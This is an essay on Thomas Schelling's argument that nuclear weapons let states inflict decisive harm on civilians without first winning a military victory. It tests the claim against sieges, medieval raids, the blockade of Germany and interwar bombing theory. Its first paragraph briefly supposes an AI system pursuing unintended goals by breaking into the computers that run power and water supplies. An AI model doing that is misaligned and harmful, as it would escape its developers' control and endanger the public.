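# Hurting without first winning: nuclear weapons, military victory and the power to punish

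## Schelling's claim and the terms it needs

In 1966 the American economist Thomas Schelling argued that nuclear weapons had changed the order of events in war. Previously, a state usually had to defeat the army of a rival about as strong as itself before it could do decisive harm to the rival's people. With nuclear weapons, either side could do that harm straight away, without first defeating the other's army, and even while losing. The question of whether military victory must come first also arises for other ways of hurting a society from a distance, such as naval blockade, bombing and break-ins at the computer systems that run power and water supplies. It arises whether the intruder is a government, a criminal gang or an AI system pursuing goals that its developers never intended.

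Schelling (1921–2016) received his doctorate from Harvard in 1948 and spent the next five years with the Marshall Plan in Europe and in the White House, according to the Nobel Prize website's biography, *Thomas C. Schelling*. He won half of the 2005 economics prize for his work in game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. He also advised President Kennedy during the Berlin crisis, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Thomas Schelling, Nobelist and game theory pioneer, 95* (2016). The argument about victory comes from Schelling's *Arms and Influence* (1966), mainly its first chapter, *The Diplomacy of Violence*, which discusses many wars and contains no equations.

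### Taking and hurting

The chapter starts by contrasting taking something with making someone hand it over. A strong enough army can seize a province, or expel, disarm or imprison the people in it. Schelling calls this brute force, which means taking, holding or destroying something directly, without needing the opponent's consent. Coercion means getting an opponent to choose what you want by threatening harm that they can avoid by complying. It relies on the power to hurt, the ability to inflict pain and loss, which gives the coercer bargaining power as long as they hold it back.

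Schelling remarks that forcible action works against weeds and floods as well as against armies. Hurting, however, needs a victim who has something to lose and can do something about it. In *Coercion Theory* (2020), an introduction for serving officers, the military historian Tami Davis Biddle writes that a coercer leaves the outcome in the target's hands, whereas an army using brute force leaves the target no decision to make. This is why coercion can obtain things that force can't, such as the target's cooperation. A policeman can get a man to walk to jail, for example, by using a hold that hurts when he resists and eases when he walks.

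The same act can be brute force or coercion, depending on its purpose. *The Diplomacy of Violence* calls it brute force to hunt down Comanches and exterminate them, and coercion to raid their villages so that the survivors would behave, though the dead might have looked much the same. An attack can also affect civilians and their leaders differently. For Londoners in 1940 the German bombs were pure violence. For Churchill they were a source of inefficiency, because they disrupted transport and made people late for work, and a few casualties weren't going to coerce him. Whether an attack can coerce therefore depends on whether it hurts the people who can grant the demand, or hurts others in a way those people cannot ignore.

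Most of the later argument depends on two further differences. The first is that opposing strengths cancel, while opposing pains do not. If two armies are evenly matched, neither can overcome the other, and each side's strength means little except in comparison with the other's. But one side's grief does not reduce the other's, and two states can ruin each other. Schelling grants that fear of being hurt in return may make a state less willing to carry out its threat, but this does not reduce its ability to do so. A party far too weak to win may therefore still be able to hurt. Schelling's example is the Jewish underground in Palestine in the late 1940s, which could not expel the British but could cause them enough pain and fear to eventually influence somebody's decision.

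The other difference between brute force and the power to hurt is timing. Brute force succeeds when an army uses it, but the power to hurt works best in reserve, because victims give in to avoid future harm. As Biddle points out, a kidnapper who kills the hostage removes the other side's reason to pay. The United States threatened to destroy Soviet society if the Soviet Union launched a surprise attack. Schelling observes that carrying out this threat would not stop the attack, so the threat could be useful only before an attack. Coercers often inflict some pain to show that they can and will, but victims comply because they expect more.

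Schelling also spells out what a threat needs in order to work, and a little algebra (his chapter has none) makes the point sharper. Let *C* be what it would cost the victim to comply, and *H* the size of the threatened harm. Let *p* be the chance, as the victim sees it, of suffering the harm after refusing, and *q* the chance of suffering it anyway after complying. Complying is the better choice when

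*C* + *qH* < *pH*, which is the same as *C* < (*p* − *q*)*H*.

A bigger weapon raises *H*, but the victim also considers the gap between *p* and *q*. If harm is coming whatever he does, the gap is zero and no weapon can extract even a small concession. Schelling makes this point about certain death, which may stun a man but gives him no choice. The coercer must therefore pair the threat with an assurance, and make clear which behaviour will bring the harm and which will prevent it. The coercer must also want the concession more than the victim's suffering, because two enemies who each wanted the other's pain above all else would have nothing to bargain over.

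Schelling's vocabulary has caused trouble, and some of it is his own fault. "Brute force" sounds like savagery, and Biddle reports that American officers dislike the phrase for that reason. In Schelling's sense, an army uses brute force when it removes a government, even with hardly a casualty. A kidnapper uses coercion, even if he returns the victim unharmed. Within coercion, Schelling separates deterrence, a threat meant to stop someone from starting something, from compellence, a word he coined for a threat meant to make someone act. Biddle found a draft of the American military's basic doctrine that applied "compellence" to what Schelling called brute force, reversing his distinction between brute force and coercion.

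### What an army used to do for both sides of the ledger

Two terms from the political scientist Robert Powell help describe what changed. Punitive capability is the ability to impose costs on an opponent. Defensive capability is the physical ability to limit the costs an opponent can impose on you. Powell takes this second idea from Glenn Snyder.

The word "physical" matters because a city may be standing for either of two reasons. Interceptors might be able to shoot down whatever the enemy sent against it, in which case its government has defensive capability. Or the enemy might fear what would happen to his own cities, in which case the government has only punitive capability and is relying on the enemy to think clearly about it.

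Before nuclear weapons, countries relied largely on their armies both to protect their own people and to hurt the enemy's. An undefeated army kept the enemy away from the people behind it, and could reach the enemy's people if it broke through. Military victory means defeating or disarming the opposing forces so that they can no longer shield what lies behind them. It improved both capabilities, because the victor could then hurt the loser at will and the loser could do little in return.

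Schelling saw the Cold War of the mid-1960s as quite different. He writes that nobody believed the Soviet Union could take Hawaii, New York or Chicago, but nobody doubted that it might destroy people and buildings there. Everyone took it for granted that the United States could destroy a large part of Russia. Whether it could avoid devastation itself while doing so was "at best arguable", and conquering Russia by force was practically out of the question. In Powell's terms, both governments had enormous punitive capability and rather little defensive capability, though neither had won a military victory. "Decoupling" is a convenient word for this separation of punitive capability from military victory, in which a state no longer has to win before it can inflict harm.

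### The argument, premise by premise

Put in order, the claim runs as follows.

1. Between roughly equal powers, an undefeated army shielded the people behind it.
2. Decisive harm to those people therefore had to wait until the enemy had won a military victory.
3. Nuclear weapons, with the aircraft and missiles that carry them, let a state do decisive harm past an army that is still undefeated.
4. Victory is therefore no longer necessary for hurting the enemy, and it no longer protects the victor from the enemy's power to hurt.

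The first two steps are claims about history, and Schelling hedges them more than his summaries suggest. When he says that victory had been "the price of admission" to coercive violence, he has in mind wars between "anything like equal powers" in the century that ended with the Second World War. He attributes this to technology and geography, and rejects the explanation that civilized countries preferred to spare civilians. Where one side was much stronger, it could often skip the battle and go straight to punishing people, and he gives many examples from Caesar onwards. His premise therefore allows for strong states burning weak peoples' villages, but it would be in real trouble if one great power had forced another to give in by hurting its population while its army was still in good order.

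"Decisive" also needs defining. Civilians suffered terribly in many wars before either side had won, but Schelling claims that this suffering did not by itself settle those wars. A critic could fairly ask how much suffering would have counted as decisive, and Schelling gives no threshold. Decisive harm has to mean something like harm great enough to make the enemy government give way, whatever the state of its army.

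The new element in step three is that killing on an enormous scale can come before military victory. Schelling denies that nuclear weapons first made killing on that scale possible. By August 1945 Japan was defenceless, and he thinks the United States could probably have exterminated its population without nuclear weapons, given time and a persistence he does not believe it would have had. He says nuclear weapons can do little to defenceless people that an ice pick can't. But Japan was defenceless because it had already lost control of the sea and air around it, so this killing would have come after military victory.

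The conclusion has two halves, and the first can hold without the second. The first needs only one nuclear power, since a state with the only bombs in the world could hurt an enemy without beating its army. The second, that winning no longer protects the victor from being hurt, requires the enemy to have nuclear weapons too, and to have them still in working order when he is otherwise losing. Schelling notes that in older wars the defeated could not do to the victors what the victors did to them. He adds almost at once that nuclear weapons may not change this after all, because a successful surprise attack might destroy the loser's weapons before he can use them. Anne-Marie Slaughter is less cautious in her introduction to the 2020 edition of *Arms and Influence*, where she concludes that everything becomes bargaining because victory in a great war can no longer be told apart from cataclysm.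 That is a fair account of where the book ends up, but it omits Schelling's insistence that the loser's weapons must survive.

The four steps concern the ability to hurt, and they don't establish that a state which can hurt without winning will get what it wants. The inequality above gives several reasons why it might not. Giving in may mean too great a loss for the victim, or he may doubt that the harm will come or that it will stop if he gives in. Schelling says only that the power to hurt is now comparable to the power to take and hold, "perhaps more than commensurate, perhaps decisive".

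### Hippias's children

Schelling's most compact illustration, given in a footnote, is the siege of Hippias, the tyrant of Athens, about 2,500 years ago. In Herodotus's *Histories* (1920 translation), Hippias took refuge on the Acropolis, where the Spartan king Cleomenes besieged him together with Athenians who wanted to be free of him. (Schelling describes an army of Athenian exiles with Spartan help, which reverses the emphasis but doesn't affect the argument.) The attackers had already routed Hippias's Thessalian cavalry on the way in, but the fortress was harder to take. Hippias's family had plenty of food and drink, the Spartans had no plan for a long blockade, and Herodotus thinks the Spartans would have gone home after a few days.

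Then the besiegers caught the family's children as they were being smuggled out of the country. Hippias and his relatives agreed to leave Attica within five days in exchange for the children's return.

The siege was failing as brute force, and capturing the children did not change that, since the wall was as strong as before and the storerooms were as full. But the besiegers could now hurt the children, who were outside the wall and mattered more to Hippias than Athens did. He could not take them back by force, and the bargain was worth his while because the besiegers could return them unharmed once he had done as they asked. In the terms of the inequality, *H* was very large and *q* was, as far as he could tell, close to zero.

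Schelling points out that if someone can kill children at long distance, with nuclear weapons or with the V-1 flying bombs that Germany launched at Britain in 1944, the children "do not need to be caught first". The besiegers of the Acropolis needed a stroke of luck to get at what Hippias cared about, but a government with missiles does not, because every family in the enemy country is within range from the first day. Schelling adds that the bargaining gets more complicated if each side can hurt the other's children, as Washington and Moscow could.

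The comparison is weaker in one respect that the footnote leaves out. Cleomenes could end his threat by handing the children back. A state with missiles can threaten a city's people more easily because it doesn't have to hold them, but it also can't return them. A victim who gives in remains just as exposed as before and can rely only on the coercer's word or interests, which makes it harder for the coercer to assure the victim of safety.

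### Four conditions

For harm to come before victory between comparable opponents, and to be of any use in bargaining, four things have to be true:

- Reach: the coercer can deliver harm without first defeating the defender's forces.
- Weight: the few attacks that succeed hurt enough to matter to the whole society.
- Survivability: the means of hurting outlast the opponent's attempt to destroy or remove them.
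- Control: the coercer can withhold, inflict and stop the harm as the victim's behaviour requires.

This list summarizes points that Schelling and the strategist Bernard Brodie made twenty years apart, though neither gives the list himself. Reach and weight come mostly from the opening chapter of *The Absolute Weapon*, by Brodie, Wolfers and colleagues (1946); survivability from the next chapter, Brodie's *Implications for Military Policy* (1946); and control from Schelling's *The Diplomacy of Violence*.

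## Why an enemy's army usually had to be beaten first

An undefeated army protected its country's civilians mainly by keeping the attacker from reaching them. *The Diplomacy of Violence* explains that in land war two armies tend to face each other along a line, each covering its own country while trying to push into the other's. An attacker who breaks through by a few miles reaches a few villages. One who breaks through by a hundred has probably overrun depots and headquarters and scattered the units that held the line, so the defending army can no longer function and the fighting is nearly over. An attacker could therefore rarely get far enough to do terrible harm to the population while the defending army was still in good order.

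Schelling's main example is the Western Front of the First World War. The Germans could not kill French civilians by the million because the Allied armies were in the way. They were not holding back in the hope that the Allies would spare German civilians. Schelling does not qualify this, but from 1914 Germany occupied most of Belgium and a strip of northern France, and could have done almost anything to the millions of people who lived there. Even that much power over civilians was not decisive, since France and Britain fought on.

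### A contest of strength, then a defenceless loser

Powell describes wars of this kind as having two stages. In the first, the armies fight a contest of strength, and each population is fairly safe as long as its own army holds. In the second, the loser can no longer protect anyone, and the winner can punish it or threaten to. The stages came in that order because the same army both protected its own people and threatened the enemy's. Schelling similarly argues that a "clean" war, in which soldiers fight only soldiers, postpones the violence against civilians and settles which side will be able to use it.

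Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian general whose *On War* appeared in 1832, had come to much the same view from a soldier's perspective. To make an enemy do your will, he wrote, you have to put him in a position more unpleasant than the sacrifice you are asking for. It must not look temporary, or he will hold out for something better. The worst position is to be defenceless, so a commander should try to make the enemy defenceless. In practice this meant reducing the enemy's forces until they could not carry on the war, and then occupying the country, since the enemy might otherwise raise a new army there. Even then, Clausewitz thought, the war was not over until the government signed a peace or the people submitted.

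His remark about temporary positions suggests that an undefeated army protected a country not just by keeping the enemy out but also by giving the government a reason to wait. A government with an army in good order can hope that its luck will turn, so it may put up with suffering that it would not endure with no prospect of stopping it.

Having to win first also weakened threats made in advance. In the inequality *C* < (*p* − *q*)*H*, *p* is the victim's estimate of the chance that harm will follow a refusal. If the attacker must win before doing the harm, *p* cannot be larger than the victim's estimate of the attacker's chance of winning. Suppose the victim puts that chance at 50%, and believes the attacker would certainly punish him after winning but would leave him alone if he complied. A threat of losses worth 100 can then extract a concession worth at most 50, and less if the victim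 is more optimistic. Wirtz (2018) argues in *How Does Nuclear Deterrence Differ from Conventional Deterrence?* that threats made with conventional weapons are "contestable" because battles are so hard to predict that the victim may doubt whether the other side can do what it threatens.

Schelling illustrates the whole sequence with a story from Xenophon, the Greek soldier and historian. A commander had scattered the enemy's fighters and occupied their land. The next day he burned the captured villages, then sent some of his prisoners to warn the people hiding in the hills. If they didn't come down, settle in their houses and submit, he would burn their villages and crops too, and they would starve. The battle had given him the houses and fields, but only a threat could make people live there and obey him. Schelling therefore calls military victory "but the price of admission". (He describes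 the commander as a Persian fighting in Asia Minor, but in Xenophon's *Anabasis* he is Seuthes, a Thracian prince, and the villages are in Thrace.)

The American war against Mexico in 1847 followed the same order, with much less burning. American troops captured Mexico City and traded it back for everything Washington wanted from the war. Schelling notes that they didn't have to spell out what they could do to the city, because the Mexicans already knew what had happened at Vera Cruz. General Winfield Scott had shelled that town for two days, then refused a truce to let women, children and neutrals leave, counting on their distress to hasten the surrender. Vera Cruz is a small exception, since Scott hurt the townspeople while the garrison was still holding out. Besieging armies have often been able to do this, because civilians and soldiers are shut up together within range of their guns,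 but they first have to reach the town and surround it.

### Opponents with no line to hold

Two sides don't need to fight a contest of strength if both already know who would win. *The Diplomacy of Violence* compares two of Hitler's victims. Austria was vulnerable to his threats before any fighting, but France became vulnerable only when its army collapsed in 1940. In the inequality, Austria's leaders could put Hitler's chance of winning close to 1, so the need to win first barely weakened his threat.

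When Julius Caesar conquered Gaul, he sometimes had to fight through armed men before he could punish a tribe, and sometimes met no opposition and could punish it directly. His soldiers found the fighting more glorious, but Schelling thinks that Caesar, as governor, saw enemy troops only as an obstacle. He preferred to keep several hundred hostages from the tribes he distrusted in his camp, where he could carry out a threat without marching anywhere.

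The Cheyennes in 1868 posed a different problem for the United States Army, because they would not stand and fight. Their mobility protected them as a line of trenches protects a country. In the warm months their ponies could live on grass, and they raided where they liked. In winter they camped in remote places and could not easily move their animals or villages, so General Philip Sheridan waited until then to attack the camps. He said he wanted to rid the Indians of the idea that they were safe from punishment. He wasn't trying to bring on a decisive battle, which Schelling thinks would have been futile to attempt.

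In the 1920s and 1930s British aircraft punished Arabian tribesmen who had no real defence against them. Charles Portal, who later commanded the Royal Air Force, explained in a lecture quoted by Schelling that the tribe had to have an alternative to being bombed, and that the British had to tell it as clearly as possible what that alternative was. Portal also thought that a victory which spared the losers' lives and feelings could last as well as one that caused heavy losses. Some thirty years before Schelling wrote, he had recognised that punishment must come with an assurance. But the British could make their offer at once only because they had no opposing air force to defeat first.

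A civil war can also prevent an army from shielding civilians. In Algeria the French army could not put itself between the nationalists and the people they attacked, because the nationalists lived among them. It kept trying to turn the war into a contest of strength by hunting the nationalists down or screening them off. Schelling writes that the French eventually resorted to inflicting pain themselves, without success. Premise 1 assumes that attackers come from outside and that defenders can tell from where.

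### Raids that went round the army

Those cases leave open whether comparable states could punish each other without fighting a battle first. During the Hundred Years War, English armies repeatedly rode deep into France, burning and looting, in raids known as *chevauchées*. In the autumn of 1355, Edward, the heir to the English throne, later known as the Black Prince, led about 5,000 or 6,000 English and Gascon soldiers from Bordeaux across southern France almost to the Mediterranean and back. According to Rogers (2020), a review of a book on the campaign, this small force burned and pillaged thousands of square miles in fifty-nine days. It left Carcassonne, Narbonne and other large towns in ruins or without the suburbs outside their walls. The French king's lieutenant in the region, the count of Armagnac, had more men but avoided the raiders.

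The French army was therefore undefeated but did very little to protect the population. A fourteenth-century army was too small to hold a line across a kingdom. It could stay inside a walled city, as Armagnac's did at Toulouse, while the enemy passed a few miles away. It took a long time before armies could stand between an enemy and a whole population, as Schelling describes. The Western Front ran unbroken from the sea to Switzerland only because each side had millions of soldiers and railways to supply them.

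Historians disagree about what the raiders wanted. John Gillingham held that medieval commanders mostly avoided battle because it was so risky, and made war by devastating land and capturing towns and castles. H. J. Hewitt, in a study of the Black Prince's expedition quoted in *Conflitti Militari e Popolazioni Civili*, thought that destroying houses and the means of staying alive was itself an important purpose of the raids. Clifford Rogers argued instead, in *War Cruel and Sharp* (2000), that Edward III, the Black Prince's father, almost always wanted a battle on his own terms and burned the countryside to provoke the French king into attacking him.

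Michael Prestwich, reviewing that book in 2001, found the case well argued but stronger for some campaigns than for others. English armies fought best on foot in a prepared defensive position, so they had to goad the enemy into attacking them. This fits Rogers's argument and helps explain why there were so few battles. But the devastation of Lothian early in 1356, which became known as Burnt Candlemas, was meant to punish the Scots. In his reply, Rogers agreed that Edward was not aiming at a battle that year, although he would have been overjoyed to get one. Edward wanted to put pressure directly on the Scottish commons and magnates, who otherwise had little reason to support the peace terms he had agreed with their king. This was coercion in Schelling's sense, since the harm fell on the people whose consent Edward needed.

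The 1355 raid seems to have had more than one purpose. Madden (2014), in *The Black Prince at War*, tried to identify the prince's aims by calculating how much food and water the men and horses needed and which roads could have supplied them. She concludes that in mid-November he took the harder route, south of Carcassonne, which makes sense only if he was looking for Armagnac's army. She also thinks he wanted to punish Armagnac for encroaching on English Gascony and to show the people of Languedoc that their king could not protect them. The people of Carcassonne offered the English a huge sum to spare the town, but the English refused and burned it, which counts against reading the raid as plain extortion.

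The dispute matters less to Schelling's premise than it might. If Rogers is right, the English burned villages to bring the French to battle, and the battle was what mattered. If the raids were punishments, they did achieve something without a battle, since several border lords went over to Edward after 1355 and Jean II of France had less money and authority. But the large concessions came in 1360, after the English had beaten the French army at Poitiers and captured the king.

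A Scottish success against England is harder to reconcile with the premise. In 1327 Edward III's army caught up with Scottish raiders at the river Wear in northern England. The two armies camped on opposite banks for some days, until the Scots slipped out of Stanhope Park and went home round the English. England made peace the following year, and the weaker kingdom got what it wanted while the stronger one's army was still in the field. According to Boydell & Brewer, the publisher of *War Cruel and Sharp*, Edward adapted his French strategy from that of Robert Bruce, the Scottish king who had forced this peace on him. The raids were not the only cause, since Bruce also benefited from his earlier victory at Bannockburn and from England's new and shaky government. But they make it very hard to argue that an enemy's army always had to be beaten first.

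Later raids did much worse once the defenders learned to wait. In 1373 John of Gaunt, another of Edward's sons, marched some 9,000 men more than 1,500 kilometres from Calais to Bordeaux. He caused great devastation, but lost about two-thirds of his force and gained very little. In 1522 Thomas Howard, earl of Surrey, led an English and Imperial army of 11,000 through the country around Boulogne, burning everything in the hope of provoking Francis I of France into a battle. The duke of Vendôme watched from the walls of Montreuil as his own village and castle burned. The French stayed behind their walls until the English went home.

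The next year Howard did the same on the Scottish border, but this time he said he would burn the crops unless the Scottish lords abandoned their regent, the duke of Albany. Margaret Tudor, the Scottish king's mother, told him it would be useless, because the lords cared nothing for the sufferings of the poor and laughed at them. She had reason to exaggerate, since she wanted him to stop. But she had identified a weakness in this kind of warfare, because the people the raiders could easily reach were peasants, who did not choose the regent.

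William Tecumseh Sherman's march through Georgia in 1864 came closer to the people whose support mattered. The Confederate states were fighting a popular war, and Sherman hoped to make Southerners tire of it. If they wanted peace, he wrote, "they and their relatives must stop the war". He too bypassed the enemy's main armies. Schelling regards the march as a conscious use of the power to hurt, and adds that it might have made even more sense if the North had been losing. But he also calls it an episode in a war that was mostly a contest between armies. The timing supports this, since the Confederacy gave up the following spring, when its armies surrendered. The Confederates had hoped to lay waste enough Northern territory to negotiate their independence, but they never had the strength to do it.

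### The blockade of Germany

Naval blockade is a more serious test, because it hurt a great power's whole population while that power's army was among the strongest in the world. From August 1914 the Allied navies, chiefly the British, tried to stop goods from reaching Germany by sea. They could do this without getting past the German army, but they had to keep the German fleet from breaking the blockade. They therefore still had to win a contest of strength, though it was at sea and mostly over before the hunger began.

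Estimates of civilian deaths from diseases related to hunger and malnutrition range from 478,500 to 800,000, according to Alan Kramer's *Naval Blockade of Germany*. In 1918 the German government put the figure at 763,000. It had an obvious interest in a high number, but the British official history also attributed more than 750,000 civilian deaths to hunger and extreme privation (Cundy 2015, *Britain's Hunger Blockade of Germany, 1914-1919*).

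A German study of 1928 reached a much lower figure by counting civilian deaths above the prewar level, which it attributed mainly to shortages of food and fuel in 1917 and 1918. According to *Blockade of Germany (1914–1919)*, a study sponsored by the Carnegie Endowment in 1940 drew on this work. It attributed 424,000 civilian deaths to the war and added about 200,000 from influenza, for a total of more than 600,000. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether to count people who caught influenza in 1918 and might have survived it on a better diet. Schelling takes a side without arguing for it when he describes the Germans who died of influenza as victims of violence directed at the whole country.

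None of these methods isolates the effect of the blockade. A count of deaths above the prewar level includes deaths from all the war's effects on German health. Bad weather ruined harvests, and the German army took horses and workers from farms. Explosives factories used nitrogen that would otherwise have gone into fertilizer. All of this contributed to the Turnip Winter of 1916–17, when many Germans lived on turnips because they had nothing better to eat. In the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online, Kramer treats the causal link between the blockade and the deaths as an open question for historians.

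Even on the highest estimate, the harm came slowly. The Turnip Winter was the third winter of the war, and malnutrition kills by wearing people down over months. A government could adjust to shortages by rationing and finding substitutes, and could hope to win before they became unbearable. Germany defeated Russia while its own people were going hungry, and launched a great offensive in the west in the spring of 1918. It asked for an armistice that autumn, when its army was in retreat. The blockade had certainly weakened Germany by then, and hunger had made people weary of the war, but it is hard to say how much each of these contributed to the decision. The British prime minister David Lloyd George thought sea power was the key to victory in such a war as long as the armies could hold their own on land, so on his view the blockade still needed an army to give it time to work.

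It is also unclear whether the blockade was meant to make the war unendurable for German civilians or to deprive the German army of supplies. Schelling observes that people made both arguments at the time, and that nobody had to choose between them as long as either purpose seemed legitimate. Kramer notes that the blockaded goods included munitions and raw materials, but also food and everything else that kept the armed forces going, so economic warfare ultimately aimed at civilians as well. The British could use the same ships to starve an army, which belongs to the first of Powell's stages, and to starve families in order to pressure their government, which looks like the second stage begun early.

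The purpose of the blockade became much clearer after the armistice of November 1918. Germany could no longer fight, yet the Allies did not fully lift the blockade until German delegates had signed the Treaty of Versailles the following summer, as the Dublin Review of Books' *Starving Them Out* (2018) recounts. The victors were withholding food from a defenseless country while they waited for it to sign.

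### Which version of the premise survives

An enemy's army did not always have to be beaten first. Sheridan and the British air force punished people without a victory, and in 1327 the Scots seem to have coerced a stronger kingdom by going round its army.

"Usually" is more plausible but hard to check, because the answer depends on which wars one counts. Punitive expeditions against people with little or no army were so common that they might make up the majority in a list of every colonial and frontier war. In wars between the major European states, victory nearly always came first, but not always for Schelling's reason, that an army stood in the way. He thinks that between 1648 and the Napoleonic wars European monarchs often left civilians alone because hurting them was against the monarchs' own interests. Burning a province reduced its value to whoever won it, and turning a rival's subjects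 against him might have encouraged a monarch's own subjects to rebel.

Schelling's narrower claim, which covers only near-equal powers in the century to 1945, holds up best. It has to be limited to near-equal powers because the colonial cases would otherwise refute it. It also has to be limited to that period, because France and England in 1355 were comparable enough for either to win a war, yet English raiders burned Languedoc without first defeating a French army.

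The claim therefore rests on a fairly small number of wars, and on a judgement about the largest of them. The evidence doesn't show that hunger at home, more than defeat at the front, made Germany ask for terms in 1918. If historians could show this, the blockade would count as decisive harm inflicted without first defeating the army, and the claim would fail in the case Schelling uses most. The evidence does show that an attacker could already kill hundreds of thousands of civilians behind a standing army, if he controlled the sea and had several years to do it.

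## Bombing civilians over the army's head before 1945

A blockade took years to starve a country. Between the world wars, many people expected aircraft to do something as bad in a few days, without first winning control of the sea or breaking through an army. If they had been right, the bomber would have decoupled the power to punish from military victory, and nuclear weapons would only have made the destruction worse. George Quester's *Deterrence before Hiroshima* (1966), the main study of these ideas, traces deterrence, retaliation and limited war through strategic writing from about 1900 to 1945. Schelling cites it in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, where he warns against exaggerating how new the balance of terror was.

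### Douhet's short war

Giulio Douhet made the boldest case for the bomber. He was an Italian artillery officer who had commanded one of his army's first air units and spent a year in prison for criticizing the generals during the First World War. In *The Command of the Air*, Douhet (1921) started from the same fact about the trenches that Schelling would use forty-five years later. Nobody could reach the civilians behind the front "without first breaking through" the defensive line, but aircraft could fly over it. Douhet argued that even the strongest army Italy could put in the Alps would not stop a determined enemy from bombing Italian cities. Beating that enemy on land would not stop the bombing either, unless the victors occupied the places that kept his air force going. Schelling later reached the same two conclusions about missiles.

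He supported it with arithmetic. He assumed that 100 kilograms of explosive, incendiary or poison gas would destroy everything within 25 metres. Area grows with the square of the radius, so a circle with a radius of 250 metres needs (250/25)² = 100 times as much, or 10 tons, and the bomb casings weigh another 10. Ten aircraft carrying two tons each could therefore wreck a circle half a kilometre across. A force of 1,000 bombers, sending out half its squadrons each day, could wreck fifty city centres daily. The explosives would knock down the buildings, the incendiaries would set fire to them, and the gas would keep the firemen away.

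Douhet cared about the speed of destruction as much as the amount. He thought half the destruction of the First World War would have ended it if it had come within three months, and a quarter if it had come within eight days, because slow losses give a country time to recover. He expected fast bombing to make people flee to the countryside even from cities not yet bombed. They would soon "rise up and demand an end to the war", before their army and navy had mobilized. His evidence for panic on this scale was thin. He mentions Brescia, where mourners at a funeral for air-raid victims panicked after one of them mistook a bird for an enemy plane.

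But Douhet thought that bombers would usually have to fight first. An air force's first task was to win "command of the air", which meant stopping the enemy from flying while remaining able to fly itself. He wanted to destroy aircraft and factories on the ground, because he considered defence in the air hopeless. If an enemy with a force of size *X* can strike any of twenty targets, a defender who does not know which one needs *X* at each of them, or 20*X* in all. He allowed that when both sides had strong air forces, there might be no time to win command of the air first, and each side should then endure the damage it suffered and try to inflict more. In every other case, he moved the contest of strength from the ground to the air and expected it to be short.

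### Churchill and mutual damage

British politicians took the danger just as seriously. Stanley Baldwin, a former and future prime minister, told the House of Commons in November 1932 that no power on earth could protect the man in the street from bombs. He added that "the bomber will always get through," the line that gave Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Bomber Will Always Get Through* (2008) its title.

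Winston Churchill, then out of office, spoke on the same subject on 28 November 1934. According to Hansard (1934), the record of debates in Parliament, he expected a week or ten days of intensive bombing to kill or maim 30,000 to 40,000 people in London and drive another three or four million into the surrounding country. He wanted the government to put far more effort into finding ways to destroy bombers. Until somebody found one, he thought the only direct defence on a large scale was the certainty of being able to do the enemy as much damage as the enemy could do to Britain. If two powers could hurt each other equally and neither gained by it, he thought probably neither would start. He admitted he could not prove this in theory. In Powell's terms, Churchill proposed to rely on punitive capability because Britain had so little defensive capability.

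Victory still mattered a great deal in Churchill's account. If a country had no air force, or had lost it in battle, its enemy could bomb it until it surrendered everything the enemy demanded. The enemy could also destroy its aircraft factories one by one, so that it would never recover. Because a country could lose its means of retaliation by losing an air battle, Churchill asked for an air force substantially stronger than Germany's.

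He also told the House why Germany had not carried out a large incendiary raid it had planned against London in 1918. He said the Allied armies were already advancing, and the German leaders did not want to face the victors' fury afterwards. He offered no evidence for this, and other explanations are possible. If he was right, Germany could still hurt London but chose not to because it was losing on the ground. The power to hurt an enemy is worth less to a government that expects to be at that enemy's mercy within months.

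Churchill's prediction did not come true for ordinary bombs, since Britain and Germany were bombing each other's cities by the end of 1940. It was more accurate for poison gas, which both countries had but neither dropped on the other's cities. So nobody tried Douhet's full plan, in which gas would stop people from putting out the fires.

### London, Hamburg and German morale

German aircraft attacked Britain by day in the summer of 1940. Radar showed the British where each raid was heading, so they could send the same fighters to whichever target was in danger and did not need anything like Douhet's 20*X*. The 1983 introduction to Douhet quotes Brodie's verdict that the battle was "an outright victory for the defense", although the Germans had been following Douhet's precepts quite literally. Heavy losses then drove the Germans to bomb at night. According to Military History Matters' *The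 Command of the Air by Giulio Douhet*, the bombers now got through, but the Blitz broke neither London's infrastructure nor its morale. It killed somewhat more than 40,000 civilians across Britain in about eight months. Churchill had feared a comparable number of casualties in London alone within ten days.

Germany suffered far worse. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *Summary Report* (1945) estimates that Allied bombing killed some 300,000 German civilians, wounded 780,000 and made 7.5 million homeless. Most later estimates of the deaths are higher. The bombing destroyed or badly damaged about a fifth of the country's homes. The Survey's *Summary Report* (1946) on the Pacific war states that Allied aircraft dropped almost 2.7 million tons of bombs in the European war, of which 1.36 million fell inside Germany. At Douhet's rate of 20 tons for each circle half a kilometre across,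 the bombs that fell inside Germany should have wrecked about 13,000 square kilometres, some fifteen times the area of Berlin. He had assumed that crews would spread their bombs evenly and waste none, but only about a fifth of the bombs that American crews aimed at precise targets landed within 1,000 feet of the aiming point.

The Royal Air Force turned to bombing cities partly because other approaches had failed. It tried attacking German industry by day in 1940 and gave up when the losses became unbearable. It then tried to hit oil, aluminium and aircraft plants at night, but its crews could not find them often enough, though they could usually find a city.

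The raids on Hamburg came closest to what Douhet had described. On three nights in late July and early August 1943, the Royal Air Force destroyed about a third of the city's houses. German estimates of the dead ran from 60,000 to 100,000, though historians now put the number nearer 40,000. The armaments minister, Albert Speer, told Hitler that further attacks like these might end the war quickly. The attacks continued, but they were spread over many months, and the United States Strategic Bombing Survey found that no later raid had the same shock effect. That fits Douhet's point about speed. Germany had time between raids to clear the rubble, and war production in the cities the Survey studied recovered substantially within a few weeks of a raid. Total German war production kept rising until the autumn of 1944.

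The Survey also questioned a cross-section of people in western and southern Germany. Bombing had badly lowered their morale. They no longer believed in victory or their leaders, and wanted above all for the war to end. The Survey concluded that they would have voted to end it well before the surrender. But they had no vote, and in 1944 the authorities arrested one German in every thousand for a political offence. Workers mostly kept working. Douhet had expected frightened people to force their government to make peace, but had not thought enough about a government that could arrest them. Margaret Tudor had raised much the same objection to Howard's threats against the Scots.

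The bombing of Germany is an imperfect test of coercion, however. From January 1943 the Allies demanded unconditional surrender, which made *C*, the cost of complying, about as large as it could be for Hitler and the men around him. They could expect to lose their power and probably their lives, and might have responded differently to a smaller demand. Moreover, the Allies planned to win by invading once they controlled the air, although some airmen believed that bombing alone could force Germany to give up.

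### Why bombers needed a victory of their own

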